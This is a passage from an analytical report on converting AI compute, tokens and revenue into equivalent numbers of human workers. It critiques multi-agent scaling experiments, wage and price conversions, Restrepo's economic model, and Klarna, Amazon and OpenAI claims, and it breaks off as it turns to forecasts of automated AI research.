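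Some limit almost certainly exists, but the argument doesn't show how high it is. If existing methods could make use of a billion AI researchers, the limit wouldn't affect most of the copy counts in earlier sections. Trammell calls this an empirical question that hardly anyone has studied and proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measure each group's progress over a fixed period. Because every group would have the same starting point and deadline, researchers wouldn't mistake ideas getting harder to find for duplicated work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the number of useful agents.

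### More agents or more tokens?

Larger groups of agents usually use more tokens, so a better result doesn't by itself show that working as a group helped. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, separated the two by giving single agents and small teams equal budgets. They tested nine models on up to six kinds of task, in 260 configurations. The later experiments by Tan, Wang and their colleagues also held the budget constant:

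| Study | Comparison | What was equal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Small team vs one agent | Token budget | From 70% worse to 81% better; 0.3% worse on average |
| Tan and colleagues | Four separate agents vs one | Token cost | Better by 10% to 21% on three tasks, no real gain on the fourth |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten teams of ten vs 100 separate agents | Agent-hours | 27% better on average over 12 tasks |
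| Wang and colleagues | Ten teams of ten vs one team of 100 | Agent-hours | 8% to 30% better on all four tasks tested |

The 81% gain in Kim's study came from financial analysis. One agent studied regulatory news, another studied company filings, and a third studied the effects on operations, while a coordinator combined their findings. The 70% loss came from planning in a version of the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the last. In one example, a single agent needed three turns to make an object, while a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

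Teams with a coordinator took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks that the single agent completed more than 45% of the time, since there was less to gain. The study used 2025 models, none stronger than GPT-5, and its largest teams had nine agents. The 45% figure may not hold for newer models, but in Wang's experiments with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams likewise added little on tasks that were easy for the model and much more on hard ones.

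Wang's 100 separate agents all attempted the same task for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer picked the best result. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best is:

**average score + standard deviation × a(N)**

The factor a(N) is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. On one of the 12 tasks, classifying points in a network, single agents using Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The formula predicts a best score of about 70 from 10 agents, 82 from 100 and 90 from 1,000. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams, with 100 agents in total, should score about 92. On this task, 100 agents in teams should do slightly better than 1,000 working separately. The formula is rough, and it correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks.

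Teams did better because agents shared discoveries on a forum, but the sharing also led them to copy each other. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Wang and colleagues blame this convergence for the poor results of the largest teams. The forum's index may have contributed, since it showed only the newest and unread posts in teams of 64 and 100. The larger team sizes also had no more than five runs each.

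The gains depended on having a scorer. Even then, 100 agents produced one better solution to one problem, not 100 finished pieces of work.

Wu and colleagues varied the number of agents from 1 to 32 on eight web-development tasks and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in a team of about eight. They treat this as the optimal team size, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent used the fewest overall. Their measure also doesn't show which team size did the most useful work per token.

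### What communication changes

Tan's fourth task is the closest of these tests to Trammell's experiment. Agents tried to improve a short training program for a small language model, and four separate agents did no better than one. A team that shared its solutions and periodically restarted from the best one improved the model's error measure by 2%. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports a similar gain from organization. Three teams worked on the model's architecture, training schedule and optimizer, and from the tenth experiment on they stayed ahead of a single agent given the same number of experiments. That comparison didn't hold token use equal, and neither study used as many agents as Trammell has in mind.

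Putting one agent in charge has had mixed results. In Wang's tests, teams whose members could communicate only through a manager did worse than separate agents on all three tasks shown, because workers had to wait for the manager. In *AReaL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), a leader instead advised agents that each worked on the entire problem. When these agents had specialized roles and shared selectively, their programs for graphics chips ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than those from independent agents. The results may differ because Zhou's agents could keep working while the leader was busy.

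### Sixteen agents on a compiler, two thousand on a browser

Large coding projects show what many agents can build, but not how much of the result came from using many agents and how much from using more tokens. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks. They read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000.

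At Epoch AI's rate for the speed of human thought, 140 million tokens equal 583 working days, or two weeks of work for 58 people. The quality of the finished compiler suggests fewer people. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner compared it to a competent textbook version that a strong undergraduate team might produce. It could build the Linux operating system, but the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those from GCC, an established compiler, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.

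At first, the agents worked well in parallel because each could take a different failing test. When they moved on to compiling Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so the extra 15 contributed nothing. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler, which let different agents find and fix different bugs. This is a small example of Trammell's parallelization technology, since more agents could do useful work even though the model and the total number of agents stayed the same.

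Engineers at Cursor had the same difficulty with a shared file in which agents claimed tasks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three, mostly because they were waiting for access to the file. Removing the file's locks helped, but the agents then avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes. The engineers made better progress after assigning some agents to plan and others to carry out single tasks without talking to one another.

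Cursor used such a system to build a web browser. Lin told Willison (2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*) that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code. One agent that combined the other agents' work became a bottleneck, so the engineers removed it. They also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one small mistake could stop hundreds of agents.

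In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour and says that useful token throughput grew in proportion to the number of agents. Neither figure measures how much of the browser worked. The peak can't have lasted long, since the project had nearly 30,000 commits when Willison wrote about it, and agents working at that rate would produce that many in about 30 hours. Lin had asked whether ten times the computing would produce ten times the meaningful output, and the published results don't answer that question.

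### When copies make the same mistakes

A thousand people asked to estimate something will make partly different errors, and averaging cancels many of them out. Copies of one model have much more in common. If every pair of copies has errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging N of them is as accurate as averaging this many independent estimates:

**independent estimates = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

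If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 1,000 copies' estimates is about as accurate as averaging 10 independent ones, and adding more copies barely helps. If the correlation is 0.5, it is about as accurate as averaging two. Trammell makes the same point about research, suggesting that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

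Agents can remove some errors by checking one another. In Kim's study, factual errors fell by 23% on average in teams that communicated, but rose by 5% when a program simply joined the answers of separate agents. The 17-fold error amplification that the paper reports for separate agents is an estimate of extra computing work, taken from records of the runs. The rate of failed tasks rose by no more than about 30%.

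Using different models could make their errors less alike, but it can also bring in weaker workers. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. With a coordinator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model. Without a coordinator, they scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member.

### How many agents can one person direct?

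If each agent needs m minutes of a person's attention every hour, one person can direct 60 ÷ m agents, or four agents at 15 minutes each. A person directing 2,000 agents would have less than two seconds an hour for each.

Reported numbers cover almost this whole range. The METR employees who used Claude Code mostly kept between one and two main agents running. Carlini directed 16 and spent most of the effort on tests and instructions instead of supervising each agent. Cursor's browser project ran for a week without human intervention.

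Some of the management in the browser project took place before that week began. An early version had a design that couldn't grow into a full browser. Lin attributes this to poor initial instructions, which the engineers revised as the project went on. They could also leave the agents alone because they expected imperfect code and didn't intend anyone outside the company to use the browser. Reviewing each commit for five minutes at the peak rate would have required 83 people working at once.

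## Do wages and prices give a better conversion?

Money is the usual way to add up things that have no common unit, and national statisticians already weight hours of labor by wages. People have tried the same with AI by dividing AI revenue by a wage, comparing the cost of running a model on a task with the cost of paying a person to do it, and working out how much chip time replaces an hour of labor.

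### Revenue divided by a wage

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* puts the annual revenue of the major AI providers at about $90 billion in early 2026. It estimates that the world's billion knowledge workers earn $50 trillion to $70 trillion a year, or about $60,000 each. Dividing the revenue by $60,000 gives 1.5 million workers.

The essay divides by the monthly price of running an agent. To get that price, it assumes an agent writes 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, or 57.6 million tokens, and multiplies that total by each model's price per token. The first row below uses the Google engineer's salary that METR chose for a cost comparison in 2025.

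| What the revenue is divided by | Cost per month | "Workers" |
|---|---|---|
| A Google engineer's salary | $23,900 | 0.3 million |
| An average knowledge worker's pay | $5,000 | 1.5 million |
| An agent on Claude Opus 4.6 | $1,440 | 5.2 million |
| An agent on GPT-5.4 | $864 | 8.7 million |
| An agent on DeepSeek V3.2 | $24 | 310 million |

The essay rejects the last figure on the grounds that DeepSeek V3.2 is too weak for the work. The three agent rows are token counts converted into workers. The essay divides revenue by the price of a token, then assumes that 57.6 million tokens make a month's work. The two wage rows show how many people AI customers could have hired with the money they spent on AI. That number would be the same even if the AI had produced nothing useful.

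### The cost of a task

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the cost of using a software engineer or GPT-5 for an hour-long debugging task. The engineer would earn $50 to $100. The tokens GPT-5 typically used on such a task cost $1 to $10, at $10 per million output tokens. GPT-5 was therefore 5 to 100 times cheaper on tasks it could do.

This comparison leaves out failed attempts and the cost of checking. If the tokens cost $5 and an engineer on $75 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing the result, an attempt costs $23.75, and nearly four fifths of that is the engineer's time.

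An older comparison used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. An eight-hour run by an agent cost about $123, while the human experts received about $1,855 on average for the same length of time. This ratio of 15 to 1 compares only the cost of eight hours, and it would have been the same if the agent had made no progress. METR's 2025 comparison is better in this respect because it counted only successful runs, more than 80% of which cost less than a tenth of what the Google engineer would have cost. But a buyer also pays for failed runs, so at a 50% success rate the cost of each success doubles.

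### Chip-hours per hour of labor

The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100 chip equals an hour of expert labor. The calculation has three steps:

1. In METR's 2025 study, $80 of model use did about as much as 13 hours of human labor, so an hour's worth cost about $6.
2. Renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud service cost roughly $12 an hour.
3. Six dollars therefore paid for about half an H100-hour.

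The rate applies only to tasks that the models in that study could already solve. At that rate, the equivalent of 4 million H100s installed at the end of 2024 would do 8 million hours of work every hour. Comparing this to a billion knowledge workers, caseymilkweed calls it roughly 1%. Counted in 40-hour weeks, however, that output equals the work of about 34 million people, or 3.4%.

This estimate divides one price by another instead of measuring chip time, and both prices include profit. If an H100 had rented for $3 an hour, the same $6 would have equaled two H100-hours, and the 8 million would have become 2 million without any change in the machines. The profits can be large. According to *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, the hardware, power and buildings behind one agent cost about $125 a month, but the user of a finished product pays about $2,950 after each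 company in the supply chain adds its margin.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate allows a check that doesn't depend on prices. In that estimate, 480,000 H100s running all day do the work of 7 million people working eight hours, which is 0.2 H100-hours per hour of labor. This is close to 0.5, but both estimates rely on METR's tasks, and Epoch AI's confidence interval corresponds to a range of 0.005 to 3.6. Any such rate also goes out of date quickly because, as Li found, newer chips run more agents for the same computing power.

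### What happens when the price falls

Suppose a provider's system does programming work each year that would take engineers 10 million hours, and all of it is usable without checking. The provider charges $5 for each of those hours, while engineers cost $75 an hour, or $150,000 for a 2,000-hour year. The provider then cuts its price from $5 to $0.50, and its customers buy the same amount of work.

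| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Human task time completed | 10 million hours | 10 million hours |
| Revenue | $50 million | $5 million |
| "Workers" by revenue ÷ wage | 333 | 33 |
| "Workers" by human task time | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost of the same work at engineers' wages | $750 million | $750 million |
| Customers' saving | $700 million | $745 million |

Revenue values the work at the AI's price, while wages value it at the human price, and customers save the difference. The two counts of workers would match only if the AI cost as much as the engineers. As the AI gets cheaper, the revenue-based count falls further below the amount of work done. A chip-hour rate inferred from prices has the opposite problem, because it overstates the work each chip does when prices fall. At $12 per H100-hour, the price cut reduces the apparent chip time for an hour of work from 25 minutes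 to two and a half, which makes each chip look ten times as productive.

Customers would normally buy more at the lower price. If they bought ten times as much, revenue would return to $50 million and the revenue-based count to 333, but the system would be doing the work of 50,000 engineers. Valued at engineers' wages, the extra 90 million hours would come to $6.75 billion. They are probably worth less than $450 million, because customers had declined to buy them at $5 each.

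### How fast has the price fallen?

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) found that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

For example, a version of OpenAI's o3 from January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, for about 30 cents a question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, 725 times less. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, far above the average, because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They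 fall 75-fold a year at first, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. The rate also depends on the subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. The newer figures are for the cost of answering a question, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses.

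Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline using a different method. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its results on many benchmarks, then measured how list prices for a given capability changed across the whole market, rather than looking for the cheapest model that reaches a score. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), whereas a 13-fold drop is a fall of 92%. Individual models hardly got cheaper, so nearly all of the decline came from new models offering more capability for a similar price. There was no measurable decline from January to July 2026.

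Zhu also looked for a fall in the price per completed task but couldn't establish one. The data were too limited to test the 13-fold figure, so this result doesn't contradict it. The token counts came from one set of measurements in mid-2026, which Zhu applied to all earlier months. They covered only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest at some level of performance in Emberson and Roodman's data.

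The 13-fold figure is the better guide to what a buyer could save by always switching to the cheapest adequate model. Zhu's figure is closer to the change in prices across the whole market, though it leaves out discounts. Estimates of work based on revenue depend heavily on which figure is used. Li and Bye estimate that leading developers' revenue has recently grown fivefold a year. If the price of a given amount of work fell 40% over that year, the developers' output grew about 8-fold, and if it fell 13-fold, their output grew 65-fold. The 65-fold figure is hard to believe, since many customers move up to newer models instead of buying last year's performance at a lower price.

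The same problem weakens caseymilkweed's forecast that the world's chips could replace 10% of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027. The forecast assumes that the cost of running models falls at least tenfold a year, and caseymilkweed cites a drop from $40 to $0.10 per million tokens for models at GPT-4's level. But even many cheap copies of GPT-4 couldn't do work that is too hard for GPT-4. Prices can also fall because companies accept losses, as Nils Lehr points out in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, and those price cuts don't increase the work a chip can do.

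Cheaper tokens also don't reduce the cost of human labor. In the debugging example with a 15-minute review, a 13-fold fall in the price of tokens would cut the total cost of an attempt by about a fifth, from $23.75 to $19.13.

### Restrepo's model: skills valued in computing

All these calculations take wages as given. If AI could do most of the engineers' work, their pay would probably change. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would determine wages in an economy where AI can do everything people do.

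The model has two premises. The first is that for every kind of work, some finite amount of computing will eventually be enough to do it. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines, and work such as therapy, where Restrepo assumes enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. The second is that the total amount of computing is limited at any moment but grows without end.

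For each kind of work, the amount done is:

**work done = human labor + computing ÷ α**

Here α is the computing needed to replace one unit of human labor. caseymilkweed's figure of half an H100-hour is an estimate of α for the software tasks that models could solve in early 2025. Restrepo lets α differ by kind of work and assumes that it eventually settles at a fixed value.

A person's skill is then worth the computing it saves. Restrepo measures this by the most computing-intensive work the person can do. Suppose someone can write code, for which α is 0.5 H100-hours, and negotiate contracts, for which it is 20. If an H100-hour is worth $3, an hour of the person's coding saves $1.50 of computing and an hour of negotiating saves $60. The person will negotiate and earn $60 an hour, regardless of how well AI does the easier parts of the job.

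Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production might be bottleneck work, and arts and crafts might be supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because a fixed number of people can't keep up with growing demand for it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but that doesn't make it pay better. If the wage rose above the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, someone would automate the job.

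Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, computing and labor add up instead of multiplying. Dividing an amount of computing by α then gives a meaningful number of workers, which it doesn't while bottlenecks remain. The number still depends on the skill. With the values above, a million H100s would equal 2 million programmers or 50,000 negotiators.

In Restrepo's model, wages don't fall to zero, because the computing used to replace a person could have done something else. Total wages are also at least as high as before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a region without AI and produced what they used to, they could earn their old wages. In an efficient economy such a move can't raise total output, so the workers must be producing at least as much where they are. This argument covers workers as a group, and some of them could still lose. It also assumes that labor and computing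 are the only scarce resources. If AI production competed with people for land or energy, total wages could fall, though Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of such resources too.

Labor's share of income still shrinks towards zero. If people and machines supply equal amounts of computing, labor receives half of all income. Once machines supply 99 times as much as people, labor receives 1%, even if no wage has changed. That point may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^21 operations a second for all the world's computers and 10^15 to 10^18 for one human brain. Even at the lowest brain estimate, 8 billion brains would have 8,000 times the capacity of the computers.

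How wages get there depends on whether computing or better algorithms are scarce. If AI can already do a task but computing is expensive, firms automate it gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, they automate a task as soon as an algorithm can do it. In that case, pay for a skill can rise while it is the only one AI still lacks, then drop suddenly when AI learns it.

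The model assumes that α settles down, which fits poorly with prices falling as fast as Emberson and Roodman report. In the model, though, a fall in α doesn't by itself lower wages. If α halved for every kind of work, each unit of computing would produce twice as much and be worth twice as much, so wages wouldn't change. A person's wage falls when α drops faster for their work than for other work, and in Emberson and Roodman's data, prices fell about twice as fast in mathematics as in games.

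Restrepo also extends the model to scientific research. Output then grows faster than computing, because AI improves technology as well as producing goods, but growth doesn't explode. That result depends on taking the growth of computing as given, and it could change if AI helped to build more chips, which then ran more AI.

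## What do companies mean when they report AI work in employees or hours?

Companies have reported AI work as customer-service agents no longer needed, developer-years saved and workdays of running time. They rarely publish the full calculation but often disclose enough to show what they counted.

### Klarna's 700 customer-service agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its new chatbot was doing work equivalent to that of 700 full-time workers, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI, whose models Klarna used, lists the results from the first month. The chatbot had 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Customer satisfaction was on par with that for human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Customers resolved their problems in less than 2 minutes, down from 11.

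These results don't produce the number 700. The table assumes that a full-time agent works 160 hours a month.

| Calculation for the first month | "Workers" |
|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations × 11 minutes ÷ 160 hours | about 2,600 |
| 2.3 million conversations × 2 minutes ÷ 160 hours | about 480 |
| Klarna's figure | 700 |

Seven hundred people could handle that many conversations only if each conversation took less than three minutes of an agent's time on average. That is possible because the 11 minutes are the customer's time, and an agent may handle several chats at once. A person also took over some of the assistant's conversations. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant and described it "basically as a filter to get to customer support", according to Fortune (2025).

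Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained the figure differently in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. He said Klarna had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. By that account, the 700 measured a drop from Klarna's usual staffing. This is a stronger kind of claim than a count of tokens or running hours because it refers to people Klarna would otherwise have paid for.

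Those people worked for outside suppliers, not Klarna, and Siemiatkowski later said that they moved to other clients and nobody lost their job, according to Customer Experience Dive. Investors still took the announcement as bad news for the suppliers. Shares in the call-center company Teleperformance fell sharply, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

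The assistant handled two thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the agents, probably because it got the easy questions, such as whether a customer had already paid. Someone who assumed that two thirds of the chats meant two thirds of the work would have estimated that it replaced 2,000 agents.

Klarna also expected the assistant to improve its 2024 profit by $40 million, or about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents. Siemiatkowski described the $40 million as the difference between what Klarna had planned to spend on suppliers and what it now expected to spend. By this description, the figure doesn't subtract the cost of building and running the assistant.

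### From 700 agents to 853

In November 2025, Siemiatkowski raised the figure to 853 agents and put the savings at $60 million, Customer Experience Dive reports. Klarna's growth could explain the increase without any improvement in the assistant. Klarna had 32% more active users than a year earlier, while 853 is only 22% more than 700. In May 2025 the assistant was still handling two thirds of inquiries. If that share stays the same while inquiries grow, the number of agents Klarna would otherwise need rises each year, even if the assistant's abilities don't change.

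Between the two announcements, Klarna changed its policy so that customers would always be able to reach a person. Siemiatkowski said in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna began a pilot, starting with two freelance agents, that let people work remotely and choose their own hours.

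Two freelancers are a very small reversal, and Siemiatkowski hoped the new arrangement would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna still outsourced, not the assistant, so it would be wrong to say that Klarna was hiring back the 700. The change matters more for the quality factor. A claim to do the work of 700 people assumes the work is as good as theirs, and Klarna relied on satisfaction scores as evidence of that. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers and poor help with complicated questions. Klarna maintained that satisfaction hadn't dropped.

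Both could be true, because if most chats are simple, good scores on those can hide bad results on the rest. Comparing the assistant with human agents on the same kinds of question would be more informative than averaging over all chats.

### Amazon's 4,500 developer-years

In August 2024, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote on social media that the company's coding assistant, Amazon Q, had saved an estimated 4,500 developer-years. Amazon had used the assistant to upgrade internal software to newer versions of the programming language Java. Jassy wrote that upgrading one application had typically taken 50 developer-days and now took a few hours.

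The estimate of 4,500 developer-years is consistent with multiplying the number of upgrades by the time each used to take. At 250 working days a year, it equals 1.125 million days, or 22,500 upgrades at 50 days each. Amazon has reported tens of thousands of upgraded applications.

Amazon counted human task time, using an upgrade by hand as the baseline. That baseline is reasonable for one application but doubtful for all of them. According to Jassy, Amazon upgraded more than half of its production Java systems in under six months. Doing 4,500 developer-years of work in six months would take 9,000 developers, and Amazon probably wouldn't have assigned that many to routine maintenance. If it would have upgraded only a fifth of the applications by hand in that time, the assistant replaced 900 developer-years of labor. The other 3,600 were extra work, which may have been valuable but didn't free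 anyone for other projects.

Developers put 79% of the automatically generated changes into use without altering them. This is good evidence of quality because it reflects what happened to real code, but it doesn't measure how long developers spent reading those changes or correcting the other 21%.

Jassy also mentioned $260 million a year in efficiency gains, which came from better security and lower infrastructure costs after the upgrades, in addition to the labor saved. Dividing that amount by 4,500 gives about $58,000, but this is not the price of a year of a developer's time.

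### What OpenAI's users ask for

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures requests to Codex, the company's coding agent, by how long they would take a person. In May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes. The share was 70.2% for requests over one hour and 25.6% for requests over eight hours.

In the underlying paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) took a random 0.1% of individual accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. A small model, GPT-5 mini, read the conversations and estimated how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need without AI. OpenAI calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact". On 1,000 programming puzzles, the model's estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average of the five fastest human times.

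These are requests, so someone who asks for a complete accounting program counts towards the 25.6% whether Codex delivers a working program, a broken one or none at all.

The percentages are also shares of users, not of requests, and one long request in a month is enough to count a user. If 100 people each send 200 requests in a month, and 26 of them each include one eight-hour request, 26% of users have asked for a full day's work, but only 0.13% of requests were that long.

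Heavier use can raise such a percentage even if the requests stay the same. If all users are alike, and each request has the same chance q of being over the threshold, a person who sends n requests in a month has this chance of being counted:

**share of users = 1 − (1 − q)^n**

The share of users with a request over eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May. If the chance of any one request being that long had not changed, each person would have had to make about 14 times as many requests. The share with a request over one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%, which would require fewer than three times as many. Heavier use alone can't account for both increases, so people have probably started to delegate longer tasks. This is a rough check because users differ widely, but the trend is more convincing than any single percentage.

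### Agent-hours at OpenAI

Johnston and colleagues also measured how long agents run for OpenAI's own employees. On June 11, 2026, the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. The daily total can exceed 24 hours because the researchers add up the time of agents that run simultaneously. Seventy-one hours is equivalent to about three agents running day and night, or nearly nine 8-hour workdays.

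The count includes gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses, for instance while a program runs. It leaves out longer gaps, when the agent is usually waiting for its user. This is a sensible way to define when an agent is working, but the hours still measure input rather than output.

The two parts of the study don't together show that the heaviest users get nine days of human work done every day, because the estimates of human time come from individual customers and the 71 hours come from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI is also an unusual workplace, with no limits on use and easy access to expert advice. In the week before June 11, about 29% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents running at once at some point, while around two thirds of users at other organizations never ran even two at once.

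OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that by August the company's whole research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Until June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked.

The ratio is an average over everyone in the organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and the typical researcher may be well below it. OpenAI also reports spending, which is very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If running time is similarly uneven, a minority of researchers account for most of the running time behind the 3.1 ratio.

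Anthropic's figure of six agent-hours for each hour its employees worked looks twice as high as the other company's. But Anthropic's agents spend much of their time waiting, and the two figures are comparable only if both companies treat waiting time the same way.

### How often people had to step in

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The analysis excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

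The investor Tunguz repeats both of OpenAI's figures, changing 3.1 to 3.14 as a joke about pi, but misinterprets them. Tunguz treats the interventions as a defect rate of about 50% and reasons that two extra machine shifts, with half their output usable, equal one shift of finished work, so a researcher delivers about twice as much as before.

This calculation counts successes as failures. The tasks in question all succeeded, and OpenAI's statement about them doesn't include the share that failed. The calculation also treats an hour of running time as an hour of human work, which could overstate or understate the human work.

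How much time agents save depends partly on how long each intervention takes. Suppose agents complete ten tasks that would each have taken a person six hours, and a researcher steps in once on six of them. If each intervention is a five-minute clarification, the researcher spends half an hour on what would have been 60 hours of work. If each takes three hours of debugging, the researcher spends 18 hours. Both cases fit OpenAI's figure, and neither total includes the time spent reviewing results or on tasks that failed.

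### Salesforce's unit of agent work

Some vendors have stopped comparing their agents to humans and instead count what the agents do. Salesforce, which sells customer management software, introduced the Agentic Work Unit in 2026. One unit is one discrete task that an AI agent completes.

This measure counts actions, not time or outcomes. An agent that looks up an order, changes the address and sends a confirmation could add three units for one solved problem. If the new address is wrong and the customer comes back, the agent may add three more. A task that would take a person ten seconds can count as much as one that would take an hour.

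A unit like this tracks useful activity more closely than tokens do, since using more words for the same task doesn't raise the count. It also doesn't suggest a workforce. But converting it to workers requires knowing which tasks the agents did and how long each would take a person. A company that bought or sold agents by the unit would also have reason to watch how finely the software divides the work, as employers found with token targets.

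### Staff and costs after the announcements

Klarna is the best case for comparing a reported equivalent with actual staff numbers, because it has published figures for several years. It had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive. By late 2025 it had about 2,907, a drop that Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* attributes to normal departures and a hiring freeze.

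The 700 agents aren't part of that decline of 2,600 employees, since they were never on Klarna's payroll, though someone who saw only the two figures might easily connect them. About 45% of the decline also came before the end of 2023, when the assistant had not yet completed its first month.

AI may still have caused part of the decline. Klarna said so when it filed to go public, and Siemiatkowski said it stopped recruiting in October 2023 because it expected AI to let it do more with fewer people. But a company that stops hiring will shrink whether or not the expected benefits arrive. Klarna also cut around 800 jobs in 2022 after investors became more cautious. The Star reports that it outsourced more of its operations in those years, which reduces headcount without reducing the amount of human labor.

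Klarna (2026) reports that its revenue grew 104% and its headcount fell 49% between the last quarters of 2022 and 2025. But revenue per employee is a poor measure of what AI contributed, because it also rises when a company adds customers, raises prices or moves work to suppliers.

Klarna's spending on customer service and operations is closer to the original claim. It rose from $44 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $53 million in the third quarter of 2025. The $60 million saving could still be real, because it is relative to what Klarna would have spent without the assistant. Spending rose 20% while active users rose 32%, so the cost per active user fell about 9%. The accounts combine customer service with other operations, so they don't show how much of that fall is due to the assistant.

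OpenAI has no equivalent of cost per customer for research. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, when it began keeping track. OpenAI expects research progress to grow more slowly than its usage figures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of people's time.

OpenAI's most direct evidence of labor saved is much smaller. Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which the questions have moved. Several teams that held office hours to help with failing experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them and used the time to improve other systems.

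## How do forecasts of automated AI research use these counts?

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress rely on an argument with four steps:

1. A company trains a model that can do everything its AI researchers do.
2. The computers that trained the model can run far more copies of it than the company has researchers.
3. The copies find better algorithms.
4. The same computers can then run more copies, or more capable ones, which carry out the next round of research.

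Step 2 uses the worker count to convert computing power into a number of researchers. Step 3 depends on effective research labor, which is research effort adjusted for quality, speed and duplicated work. The number of copies equals effective research labor only if each copy is as good and as fast as a human researcher and no two copies do the same work.

### Forecasts from 2022 to 2025

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, wrote that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Estimates of this kind divide the computation used in training by the computation needed to run one copy for a year, and assume that each copy is worth one person. For example, a training run of 10^30 operations uses as much computation as running about 320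 million copies for a year, if each copy needs 10^14 operations a second.

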